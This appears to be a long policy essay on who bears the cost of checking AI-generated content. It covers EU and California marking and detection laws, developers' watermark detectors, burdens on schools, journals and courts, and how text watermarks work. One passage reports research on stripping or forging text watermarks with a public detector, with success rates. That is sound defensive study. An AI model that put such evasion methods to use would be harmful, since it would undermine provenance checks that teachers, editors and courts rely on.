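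YouTube runs Content ID itself and gives access only to copyright owners with a large body of work that people often upload, so an amateur musician usually has to report copies by hand. In the first half of 2021, the system made about 722 million claims against videos. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them and won 60% of the disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims were wrong. That is only 0.3% of the total, but while the system saved owners work, it created work for the uploaders who had to dispute those claims, and others may have given up their revenue without disputing the claim.

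### What carries over to AI

Notice and action depends on the platform's control over the post. The network can delete the doctor's advertisement and use a hash to stop further copies. An AI developer that learns its chatbot has invented a court case can't remove the case from a brief already in the court's files, and the clerk has done the checking before there is anything to report. The developer can only change the model or suspend the customer, which may prevent the next such brief. Trusted flagger status might get a software project a faster answer about an abusive account, but the project's volunteers would still have to document the abuse without pay.

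Shared hash databases are more promising because they let many institutions use the result of one check. If 40 newsrooms receive the same fake photograph and each spends half an hour investigating it, they spend 20 hours. With a shared database, the first newsroom to investigate could add the picture's hash, and the others could find it in seconds. Developers could pay for the database even if nobody knew whose model had made the picture. The database would help less with essays and briefs, because a chatbot writes a new text each time and hashing only finds close copies. A wrong entry could also discredit a genuine photograph in all 40 newsrooms, so the photographer would need a way to challenge it.

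Challenges to a detector's labels could be funded in the same way as dispute bodies. If a developer's detector labelled a genuine photograph as AI-generated, the photographer could take the case to an independent body at little or no cost, and the developer would pay the fee whoever won. It would be clear which developer to charge because the dispute would be about its own detector, and paying for avoidable disputes would give the developer a reason to reduce the false-positive rate. Charging developers for every picture that a detector traced to them would create a worse incentive, because they could save money by making their watermarks harder to find.

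## Free checking tools as a legal duty

Microsoft chose to give PhotoDNA away. In the 2023 article *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*, the computer scientist Alistair Knott and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that AI developers should be required to provide detection tools. Before releasing a general-purpose generative model to the public, a developer would have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting its output. The developer would also have to offer a public tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of any given item.

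Developers are the obvious candidates to provide these tools because they can build a watermark into their model's output, or keep a record of everything the model writes and search it when somebody asks about a document. An outside company can only look for patterns that AI writing tends to have.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act included a duty to disclose deepfakes but none to mark AI output in general. Legislators added the marking duty while negotiating the final text in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. California's own act, SB 942, passed in 2024 and influenced the EU's detailed rules for providers. Dino Pedreschi, one of Knott's co-authors, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote those rules. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), he and two colleagues credit the Californian act with helping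 them define and negotiate the European rules.

### What the AI Act requires

DLA Piper (2026) counts four transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, two for providers and two for deployers. Article 50(2), which matters most for checking, requires the output of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated." The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost. Systems that only help with standard editing, such as spell-checkers, are exempt.

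The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50(2) doesn't specify who must be able to detect the marks or what a check may cost. A developer could argue that it is enough for regulators to have a detector. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by the independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues and published in June 2026, answers these questions for companies that sign it.

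Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations to those in the act. If that is right, the word "detectable" in the act already implied free detection. But a company that hasn't signed can try to prove its compliance in another way, and it could still make the argument about regulators. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek or xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok (European Commission, 2026).

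Signatories have to test their marks and detectors before they put a system on the market, and regularly afterwards. This is the closest the EU comes to Knott's condition of release. However, developers may do the testing themselves, and the code sets no maximum error rate, so "reliable" means roughly as good as current methods allow.

Pictures, sound and video generally need both signed provenance metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, needs no mark, which exempts many emails and comments.

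### Free detection under the code

Under the code's second commitment, each signatory provides a detector for its own marks. It can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification that others can use to build a detector. The general public must be able to check any content it may come across. A company whose system serves a closed group of professionals may limit the detector to that group, as long as the content can't easily leak out.

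Detection has to be free, except that a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. For example, a start-up with 200,000 users could charge an online shop for checking half a million product photographs a month, but the fee would have to be in proportion to the start-up's costs.

Bontcheva and colleagues also list the bodies that get unlimited free checks: regulators and law enforcement, news organisations and fact-checkers, schools, universities and independent researchers, civil society groups, and trusted flaggers. Trusted flaggers get no money under the DSA, but they do at least get free checks.

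Courts and security teams are not on the list. A judge who doubts a recording can still use the public tools, so the omission matters little for images and audio unless a court has many files to check. It matters more for text, because the code lets developers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, and its examples of such experts are largely the bodies already on the list. Even with access, courts and security teams would get detection, but they mostly need verification. The omission probably reflects the drafters' aims, since their recitals mention misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception but not the hours that institutions spend on checking.

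There are reasonable grounds for restricting access to text detectors. Text watermarks are less reliable than those in pictures, and a wrong result can lead to a false accusation. A student with access to a public detector could also keep rewording an essay until it passed. But the code requires developers to give access to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", subject to safeguards, and to lift the restriction once better methods become standard. A school or newspaper can therefore expect access from a signatory, though it may have to prove who it is and accept conditions.

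Two smaller rules would help users who get access. The company must delete what they submit after the check, except for minimal records such as traffic logs, so a journal could test an unpublished manuscript without the company keeping a copy. Users can also download a signed copy of the result, with the time and a hash of the content. If a student disputed a result, the university could prove which version of the essay it had tested.

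Some methods remain optional, including forensic detection, which looks for traces that AI generation leaves in content without any deliberate mark. It could catch pictures whose marks someone has removed, but the drafters thought no existing method good enough to meet the act's standard. Developers may also keep a record of past output to supplement marks, but the code doesn't let them rely on it alone.

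The code also requires a company that retires a detector to replace it with one that is at least as good and still recognises older marks. If the company closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities. This partly solves the problem of orphaned watermarks, but the code gives editors no right to use the authorities' copy, and a company going bankrupt may never hand it over.

For now, an editor who doesn't know which model made a picture has to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their detectors work together. They can join a shared detector, adopt a standard way to route each request to the right company, or add a readable label to their content showing which detector to use. Bontcheva and colleagues also accept other solutions that work about as well.

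### California's three acts

An early version of California's SB 942 would have required a detection tool for text as well. The version that became law in 2024 covers only images, video and audio. Marking text was much less advanced at the time, which may be why legislators dropped the text requirement.

A second act, AB 853, postponed the start from January to August 2026 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025) and added duties for other companies. The third, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, less than two months after the original duties started.

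The law only ever required each provider's tool to recognise that provider's output, but the tool's old name, "AI detection tool", suggested that it could recognise AI content in general. SB 1000's new name is "disclosure verification tool". The word "disclosure" is accurate, because the tool checks for a hidden notice that the provider has put in the file. The notice gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The notice must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible.

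The tool doesn't have to flag minor changes such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the colour, so a genuine photograph that was only brightened with AI should not be labelled as AI-altered. People must be able to upload a file or give a web address, and other software must be able to use the tool automatically. A newspaper could, for example, build the check into the system that receives readers' photographs. Providers may restrict access to prevent malicious use, according to the text on CalMatters.

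Until September, the law applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed this threshold, so a student who puts a homemade image generator online for Californians now has the same basic duty as Google. To make this manageable, the law lets providers send users to a compatible tool run by someone else, as Morrison Foerster explains.

The penalties don't vary with the size of the company either. If the authorities counted one violation a day at $5,000, a provider without a tool would owe about $1.8 million after a year, which would ruin the student but hardly affect Google. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, the maximum fine can rise with turnover, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million.

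From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data in what people post, show it to users and stop removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). The rule covers social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. It could save more work than the providers' own tools, because readers would see the information beside a picture without having to upload anything. It also addresses a common reason checks fail, which is that platforms strip out a picture's metadata.

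From that date, TechInformed reports, sites that host AI models for download also may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This is the closest either jurisdiction comes to controlling open-weight models, though it can't affect copies people already have. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users mark what they record. A photographer could then prove that a picture came from a camera, which is closer to verification than anything the law requires of AI providers.

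The EU and California have together enacted most of what Knott and colleagues proposed, but neither guarantees the public a tool for checking text. The EU's rules cover text but let developers restrict who can use the detector, while California requires a public tool but not for text.

### Rules in other countries

China gives more of the work to platforms. Under labelling rules that took effect in September 2025, providers must add visible labels to much AI-generated content and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and tell readers whether an item is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. An editor who finds a picture on a Chinese platform may therefore already see one of these labels. But an editor who receives the same picture by email has no right to a free detector under these rules.

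South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to label generative output, but not to supply a public checking tool. Labeling alone costs companies less because they don't have to run a checking service for the public, but a label is of little use to outsiders once someone has removed it.

### What developers now supply

Companies began offering tools to check pictures before the law required them to. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023, and anyone can now upload an image, video or audio clip to its Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. According to PPC Land, by May 2026 SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the Gemini check 50 million times. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items, though people have no reason to check most pictures. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces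 that the company is opening its separate detector, which it first tested with journalists, to everyone.

Other developers have adopted the same watermark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. But they don't all share a detector yet, because OpenAI's tool looks only for OpenAI's output.

That tool began as a public preview for images in May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company added audio on 31 July, two days before the European and Californian duties took effect. The tool now accepts PDFs too. Meta and TikTok also opened public checkers that summer, according to the EBU (2026), an alliance of public broadcasters.

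The law's effect is clearest for text. According to Information Age, OpenAI withdrew a tool for recognising AI-written text in 2023 because it was often wrong, and reportedly held back a text watermark because people could get round it. These technical problems remain. OpenAI's new watermark is detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages, but in only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Even so, OpenAI now marks the text that ChatGPT writes in the EU, and gives the AI Act as its reason. Elsewhere it marks text only for business customers who turn the watermark on.

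Anthropic gives the same reason but marks text worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. A European law has therefore put a watermark in essays that Claude writes for students in Ohio. By December, 19 Claude models supported the watermark, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of the older models, customers may lose the watermark if they change the settings that control how varied the wording is.

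| Developer | What anyone can check | Text with a watermark | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and audio | Text from the Gemini app and, according to Google's forum staff, from its developer service | No public tool |
| OpenAI | Images, audio and PDFs | ChatGPT text in the EU; other text if a business customer turns it on | Institutions that study provenance, if OpenAI approves them |
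| Anthropic | Files with Claude's signed metadata | Text from supported models, worldwide | Media, educational organisations, regulators and others, on request |

OpenAI's policy on text looks narrower than the code it signed. The code lists the media, fact-checkers and educational organisations among those who may need a text detector. OpenAI considers access only for research, academic and similar institutions that study provenance, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results. This excludes a newsroom that wants to check a leaked letter or a university that wants to check essays.

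OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) defends a phased approach, arguing that text watermarking and detection are early technologies with significant limitations. The drafters knew about these limitations and still listed the other bodies, which counts against a further argument the company could make, that research is the only legitimate need while the results are this uncertain.

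There is a smaller discrepancy over pictures and sound. Under the code, newsrooms and universities get unlimited free checks, while OpenAI limits automated checking. A newsroom can apply for a higher limit, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

Even Google's own staff were confused about whether its AI-generated text was watermarked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked whether text from the API carried a watermark. The game shows players AI-written scenes, so its maker is a provider under the AI Act and has to ensure that the scenes are marked. Forum staff replied that the text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. A later reply corrected this and said that the text was watermarked. When others asked how to check, they learned that no public or self-service tool could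 detect the watermark in text from Google's hosted models. That answer came before the December deadline for older systems, and it doesn't rule out private arrangements with regulators.

The game maker, which has the legal duty, therefore has to trust what its supplier says about the watermark. The code encourages but doesn't require model developers to build in marks and supply detectors for their customers.

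### What a teacher or an editor can get

A teacher in Lyon has 30 essays to mark and suspects that chatbots wrote several of them. Any that ChatGPT wrote recently in France should carry a watermark, but OpenAI won't let the school use its detector for marking. Google has no public tool for checking text. Anthropic would consider a request, since it lists educational organisations among those eligible, but its detector is still in private preview and recognises only Claude's writing. A teacher in Ohio would be worse off, because ChatGPT's text usually has no watermark there.

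An editor with a suspicious photograph can try the free checkers from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok within a few minutes. If one finds a mark, she has good evidence that the company's AI made or altered the picture, though OpenAI warns that its tool doesn't show how much. If none does, she has learned little, because the picture might be genuine, come from a developer whose tool she didn't try, or have a damaged mark. The EBU advises journalists to treat the tools as a first check and continue with traditional methods.

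Nvidia offers broadcasters and news agencies a partial alternative, a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI generation in video, whichever company's model made it. No law required Nvidia to build the detector, and the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

The same editor would struggle to check a short story or an opinion piece. Anthropic's detector is open to requests from the media, but OpenAI's isn't, and one company's detector can't rule out that another company's model wrote a text. Teachers and editors still depend mainly on commercial detectors, whose makers don't have the watermark keys.

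## What detectors can do for schools and publishers

In a 2026 survey of British students, 94% said they had used AI for assessed work, up from 88% in 2025 and 53% in 2024, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026). DeJager reports in *Teachers worried about students cheating with AI* (2026) that in 2025, 84% of American high-school students in a College Board survey had used generative AI for schoolwork. A detector that reported only whether students had used AI could therefore flag most of a class, including students who had done only what their teacher allowed.

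### The extra work in schools

Cheating is less common than AI use and harder to measure. In spring 2024 Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities, using an indirect method that made cheating easier to admit. At least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it, and 26% of daily users had. Chirikov told Kapoor that these figures are conservative and that the survey already feels like it is "from a past life".

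Many universities use Turnitin's software to check essays. Its AI detector rated 19.4% of American students' work as more than 80% AI-written, about twice the share in Britain or Australia, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026). Some of these students may have had permission to use AI.

Teachers can't rely on students to disclose AI use. In a small survey of Brazilian law students, 71% said they don't disclose it in their work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who had clearly used AI denied it. Rewards may help a little. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a programming course that gave extra credit for disclosure, in which teams reported AI use in 65.8% of submissions for one assignment and 43.6% for the next.

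Few published figures show how much staff time it takes to investigate suspected AI use. A teacher who suspects plagiarism can compare the essay with the copied source, but AI leaves no such source. Chirikov says that proving AI use can take a lot of time. Teachers in *Wording Matters* (2026) also expected enforcement to be slow, especially in large classes. One had confronted students, and some confessed, some denied it, and some accepted a failing grade without replying. If a lecturer with 200 students suspects 20 essays and spends two hours on each, the cases take 40 hours, or a full working week.

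Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which covers the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities, describes a system that relies increasingly on declarations, oral examinations and admissions of guilt. It is also often unclear what counts as misconduct. Palmer explains in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?* (2026) that academics haven't agreed on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins. In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies* (2026), Çelik objects to dividing AI use into permitted use and cheating at all, because for people writing in a second language the question is whether they are learning.

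### The extra work for publishers

Academic journals received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. These figures come from *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026), published by Silverchair, which runs the manuscript system ScholarOne. For every paper they accept, editors now reject 2.49 without sending them to reviewers, up from 1.69 in 2022. A journal that accepts 100 papers a year would therefore make 80 more of these rejections than in 2022, which would take 40 hours at half an hour each. Besides AI, Silverchair cites career pressure on researchers and long underinvestment in editorial infrastructure.

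The link with AI is clearer at one management journal, Organization Science. Its *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions have risen 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because of lower-quality AI-generated text. Editors reject most AI-written papers without review, but someone has to read enough of each to decide, and that has become harder because bad papers now look polished. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles a gloss although "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

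Magazines had the same trouble early on. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking stories after receiving about 500 machine-written ones in less than three weeks, along with about 700 written by people.

Reviewers use AI too. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a large AI conference, were fully AI-generated and more than half showed some sign of AI. Only 9% of the papers were more than half AI-written. At Organization Science, over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement. Those reviews are harder to read, and editors rely on the human ones instead, so an AI review can fill a reviewer's slot without helping the editor. However, *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) points out that many such reviews probably contain a person's own judgement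 in AI-polished prose.

Ma cites large-scale evidence that journals' disclosure rules haven't produced reliable disclosure or restrained AI-assisted writing. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three papers that journals sent out for review within two months. Munger judged all three to be largely or substantially AI-generated, with missing or incomplete disclosures, and none of the journals would act. A cap on submissions needs no detector, and the preprint server arXiv has instead limited each author to two papers a month, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026).

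### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and then draws one at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. A watermark changes how the model makes the draw. Imagine that a chatbot has written "The results were" and could reasonably continue with "clear", "striking" or "strong". Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe how the method works from there:

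1. The system combines a secret key with the preceding words to give each candidate a number, which looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It favours candidates with high numbers. Google's SynthID-Text, on which Anthropic based its own watermark, draws several candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament that the higher number wins.
3. A detector with the same key recalculates the numbers for every word in a passage and averages them into a score.
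4. If the score is above a threshold, the detector reports a watermark.

The threshold determines how often the detector flags human writing as AI-written. In a simplified version, the key favours half of all words at each step. Someone who writes 200 words without AI will use about 100 favoured words by chance, and a threshold of 117 gives a false-positive rate of about 1%. If the watermark raises the favoured share to 57%, a marked passage contains 114 favoured words on average, so the detector misses most such passages. Longer passages are easier to classify because the favoured share varies less by chance. At 400 words, a threshold of 224 gives about the same false-positive rate, and a marked passage contains 228 favoured words on average, so the detector catches most marked passages.

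The model must also have more than one sensible word to choose from. After "The capital of France is" there is only one, so the key cannot affect the choice. Short factual answers and computer code contain many such places.

### How often a detector finds the mark

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the SynthID-Text watermark on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions and wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, both with and without the watermark. The researchers then set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the unmarked texts.

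At that setting, the detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages that were 200 tokens long. At 400 tokens, it caught 56% for one model and 59% for the other. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of the prose.

The detector barely worked on code, so it would be of almost no use to someone who teaches programming. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, it would score the watermarked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs came out identical with and without the watermark.

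The researchers tested the published method rather than the systems that companies run. Google or Anthropic may use different settings, and the researchers scored texts with a simple average, although Google has also released a trained detector. OpenAI has a different watermark that is detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages, which suggests that a school could get better results than these. But no company has published error rates for its detector on real-world text, so a school would have to trust the supplier, and a student could dispute a result only through the company that produced it. Nemecek and colleagues want developers to publish matched samples with and without the watermark, and to let accredited auditors examine how they manage their keys. The samples would cost a developer little to produce.

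A watermark should be easier to detect in a whole essay than in a 400-token passage, provided the student leaves the text alone. Light editing tends to leave enough of the watermark to detect, but rewording the whole text removes it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports a tiny experiment in which another model paraphrased and summarised five watermarked texts. The detector recognised four of the five originals but none of the ten rewritten versions.

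### Detectors that judge style

Commercial detectors such as Turnitin's and Pangram's use classifiers trained on human and AI writing to estimate how likely a new passage is to be AI-written. They don't need a watermark key or any other cooperation from the AI's developer, and they can cover open-weight models, which may carry no watermark. But their errors depend on how people write, so they may repeatedly flag someone whose style happens to resemble a chatbot's.

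Detectors can mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and learners with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably.

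The best detectors have improved a great deal since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with a free one on nearly 2,000 human passages and AI versions of them. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while the free detector labelled a large share of the human passages as AI-written. GPTZero, another commercial detector, missed around half of the AI texts after they had been rewritten by a program designed to disguise AI writing.

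Pangram's error rate has stayed low in use. Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, ran it on 278 short responses that students had written before ChatGPT came out, and it flagged none. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 1%, and the detector may have seen such public texts in training. Rediff (2026) cites a reported accuracy of 99.84% on human writing, which would mean about one false flag in 600 texts. Neither result shows how often the tool wrongly flags non-native writers today. Pangram says this is rare, but its claim rests on the company's own tests.

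NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, used Pangram to enforce a rule that position papers must be substantially human-written. The organisers argued that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work, imposing it on reviewers". They first tested Pangram, which flagged none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 and none of ten human-written passages that an AI model had proofread or lightly copy-edited.

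However, the results depended heavily on the size of the text blocks Pangram judged. With its usual blocks of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored 90% or more, compared with only 12.7% with blocks of about 100 words. The organisers chose the smaller blocks to avoid overstating AI use, even though three of ten papers written by ChatGPT then scored below 90%. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4%, some partly on other evidence such as a false declaration, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

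Detectors are cheap to run, but the work that follows a flag is expensive. Reagle paid about $30 to check 578 responses, or roughly five cents each, though an essay would presumably cost more. A developer could easily afford to pay for a school's detector.

### How far to trust a flag

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the texts are marked. For example, a detector might check 1,000 passages of 400 tokens each, catching 57% of the marked ones (roughly the middle of the two results above) and wrongly flagging 1% of the unmarked ones.

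| | 200 of 1,000 marked | 20 of 1,000 marked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 114 | 11 |
| Wrong flags | 8 | 10 |
| Marked passages missed | 86 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 93% | 54% |

With 20 marked passages, a teacher who acted on every flag would accuse nearly as many innocent students as guilty ones, though the detector is as accurate as before. Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation when it switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, and a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false labels.

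Effective enforcement makes this problem worse. In Reagle's course, Pangram flagged 42% of the sampled responses in autumn 2025. The next spring, Reagle checked every response, told the students and gave zeros for AI writing, and the share flagged fell to 6%. If the share of watermarked texts checked by the detector in the table fell from 42% to 6%, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 98% to 78%. A school that based its trust in the detector on the first year's results would therefore trust it too much in the second.

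Checking a text with several companies' detectors raises the chance of a false flag. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Under the same assumptions, an honest student who hands in ten essays has the same chance of being wrongly flagged at least once by a single detector.

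Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, suggests a central verifier that would pass each text to every participating company's detector. This would save teachers a lot of trouble, but to keep the overall error rate at 1%, ten detectors would each need an error rate of about 0.1%. In the simplified example, that would raise the threshold for 400 words from 224 favoured words to 232, so the average marked passage, with 228, would go undetected. A shared tool therefore needs longer texts or stronger watermarks.

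### What a mark doesn't prove

Even a correct flag doesn't show that a student cheated. Anthropic warns that text can carry Claude's mark when Claude has only proofread, translated or summarised someone's work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press release drafted by a person and tidied up by Claude. If Claude corrects only the spelling, it copies most of the words, so the mark should be faint, but nobody outside Anthropic can yet measure how often such text gets flagged.

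Second-language writers could again be worse off. A watermark detector looks for a key, so simple vocabulary alone won't set it off. But a student who has Claude translate their own Portuguese essay, or rewrite their English, will hand in fully marked text. Whether this breaks a rule depends on the course.

Editors face a further problem because people can change text after a model writes it. Someone could alter the one sentence that makes a marked letter newsworthy, and the rest would still carry the mark. As with pictures, a missing mark is even weaker evidence of where the text came from.

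A mark is therefore a reason to investigate, and NeurIPS put much of that work on authors. Those who got a chance to appeal had to supply the paper's version history, identify a draft from before the AI edits and one from after, and show that the AI had added no new substance. The organisers thought it wrong for the research community to have to sort out these cases. That is fair to reviewers, but an honest author who didn't keep old drafts can't comply. Neither the reviewers nor the authors could make the company whose model wrote the text pay for their time.

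### Whether detectors should be public

Companies restrict their text detectors partly because they fear that people would use them to remove or fake watermarks. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by researchers at Meta, measured how much a public detector would help. Without access to a detector, having another model reword a text removed the watermark 70% to 95% of the time. A detector that answered only yes or no raised this by 4 to 11 percentage points, and faking a watermark with its help almost never worked. With a detector that showed detailed scores, fakes succeeded up to 79% of the time.

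This weakens one argument against giving teachers and the public the same tool. A student could keep rewording an essay until it passed a public detector, but one rewording would usually be enough even without access to the detector.

In October 2026, Milis and colleagues proposed using two watermark keys. For each word, the model chooses at random which key to follow. The company releases a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. If someone uses the public detector to guide their tampering with a text, the public key's signal changes more than the secret key's, and the company can notice the mismatch. A teacher could then check an essay without applying for access, and ask the company for a full check only if the student disputed the result.

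The public detector would have only half the signal, so it would be weaker on short passages. Even with the secret key, a careful forger who could see detailed public scores got up to 45% of fake texts past both checks, so a company that adopted the scheme should publish only a yes-or-no result. The experiments used the researchers' own watermarks on open-weight models, and a commercial system might behave differently.

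A public detector could still lead to false accusations, because people who know nothing about error rates could use it. But a school that had to apply for access could misread a flag just as easily. Showing the error rate beside each result, and giving no result for texts that are too short to judge, would protect students better than making users apply for access.

### Paying for staff time instead

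Teachers can also check what a student understands, whichever model the student used. In the programming course that rewarded disclosure, staff asked each student conceptual questions about finished lab work. Students seemed to understand their code better than the previous year's class, but the instructors couldn't tell whether the questions had improved that understanding or only revealed it. *Editrail* (2026) quotes an instructor whose teaching assistants hold short conversations with students about their solutions. These conversations work for code, where watermarks fail, and they don't require a developer's cooperation.

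A 15-minute oral examination for each of 200 students takes 50 hours, compared with 40 hours for investigating 20 suspicious essays at two hours each. For the extra 10 hours, the lecturer learns something about all 200 students and doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI. Examining a random quarter of the class would take 12.5 hours and might still deter most cheating.

Software can reduce the cost of oral exams. In late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis of New York University had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for about 25 minutes each, at a total cost of around $15. Many students found it more stressful than a written exam. A developer could supply this kind of tool, which would meet the teacher's need more directly than a detector does.

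Chirikov objects that examinations in controlled settings test only a narrow set of skills, and that students also need to learn by struggling with a long piece of work. An oral examination about an essay partly answers this objection, because the student still has to write the essay. Students could also work in an AI system whose logs their tutors can read, which Puccetti expects to become more common. This would spare teachers some guesswork, but students could use a different chatbot, and those who didn't would give up some privacy.

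The Jakarta Post reported in October 2026 that many American universities already shun AI detectors. Reagle, whose detector seemed to work, is giving up on it too. After the strict enforcement began, an unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week, and Reagle received the lowest teaching evaluations from 2019 to 2026. Reagle now plans to replace well-written reading responses with in-class quizzes. Free access to a perfect detector wouldn't have prevented the drops or the low evaluations.

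If developers had to pay for staff time, the largest of them could afford it. Britain has about 2.9 million students in higher education. Giving each one a 15-minute oral examination once a year would take 725,000 hours and cost about £22 million at £30 an hour. Examining every student in ten courses a year would cost ten times as much.

For journals, the equivalent would be paying people to screen submissions. A detector could help sort them, but Organization Science already rejects most AI-written papers on quality alone, so its editors mainly need more time. Munger's title similarly argues that editors should reject bad AI-written articles because they are bad.

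### Teacher training that developers fund

Some developers already help pay for teacher training. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers set up to train 400,000 teachers over five years. The union runs the academy, so the arrangement is closer to a fund than to a tool the companies designed.

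Training could be a cheap countermeasure if it taught teachers to set assignments that a chatbot can't easily complete, or to interpret a detector's result correctly. But the academy exists largely to help teachers use AI in their work, which also serves the companies' interest in selling to schools. The companies chose the amount, which works out at $57.50 per teacher, and they can stop paying when the commitment ends. At $30 an hour, $57.50 would pay for seven 15-minute oral examinations.

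## Verification tools for courts

Unlike a teacher, who may need to know who wrote an essay, a judge can usually rule on a brief without knowing its author. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that didn't exist. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked enough, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court never established where the cases came from. It struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

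Invented citations are the best-known burden AI places on courts. Courts also receive more and longer filings from people without lawyers, and they sometimes have to decide whether a recording or picture is genuine. A citation checker handles invented citations well but does little about the other two problems.

### Invented citations

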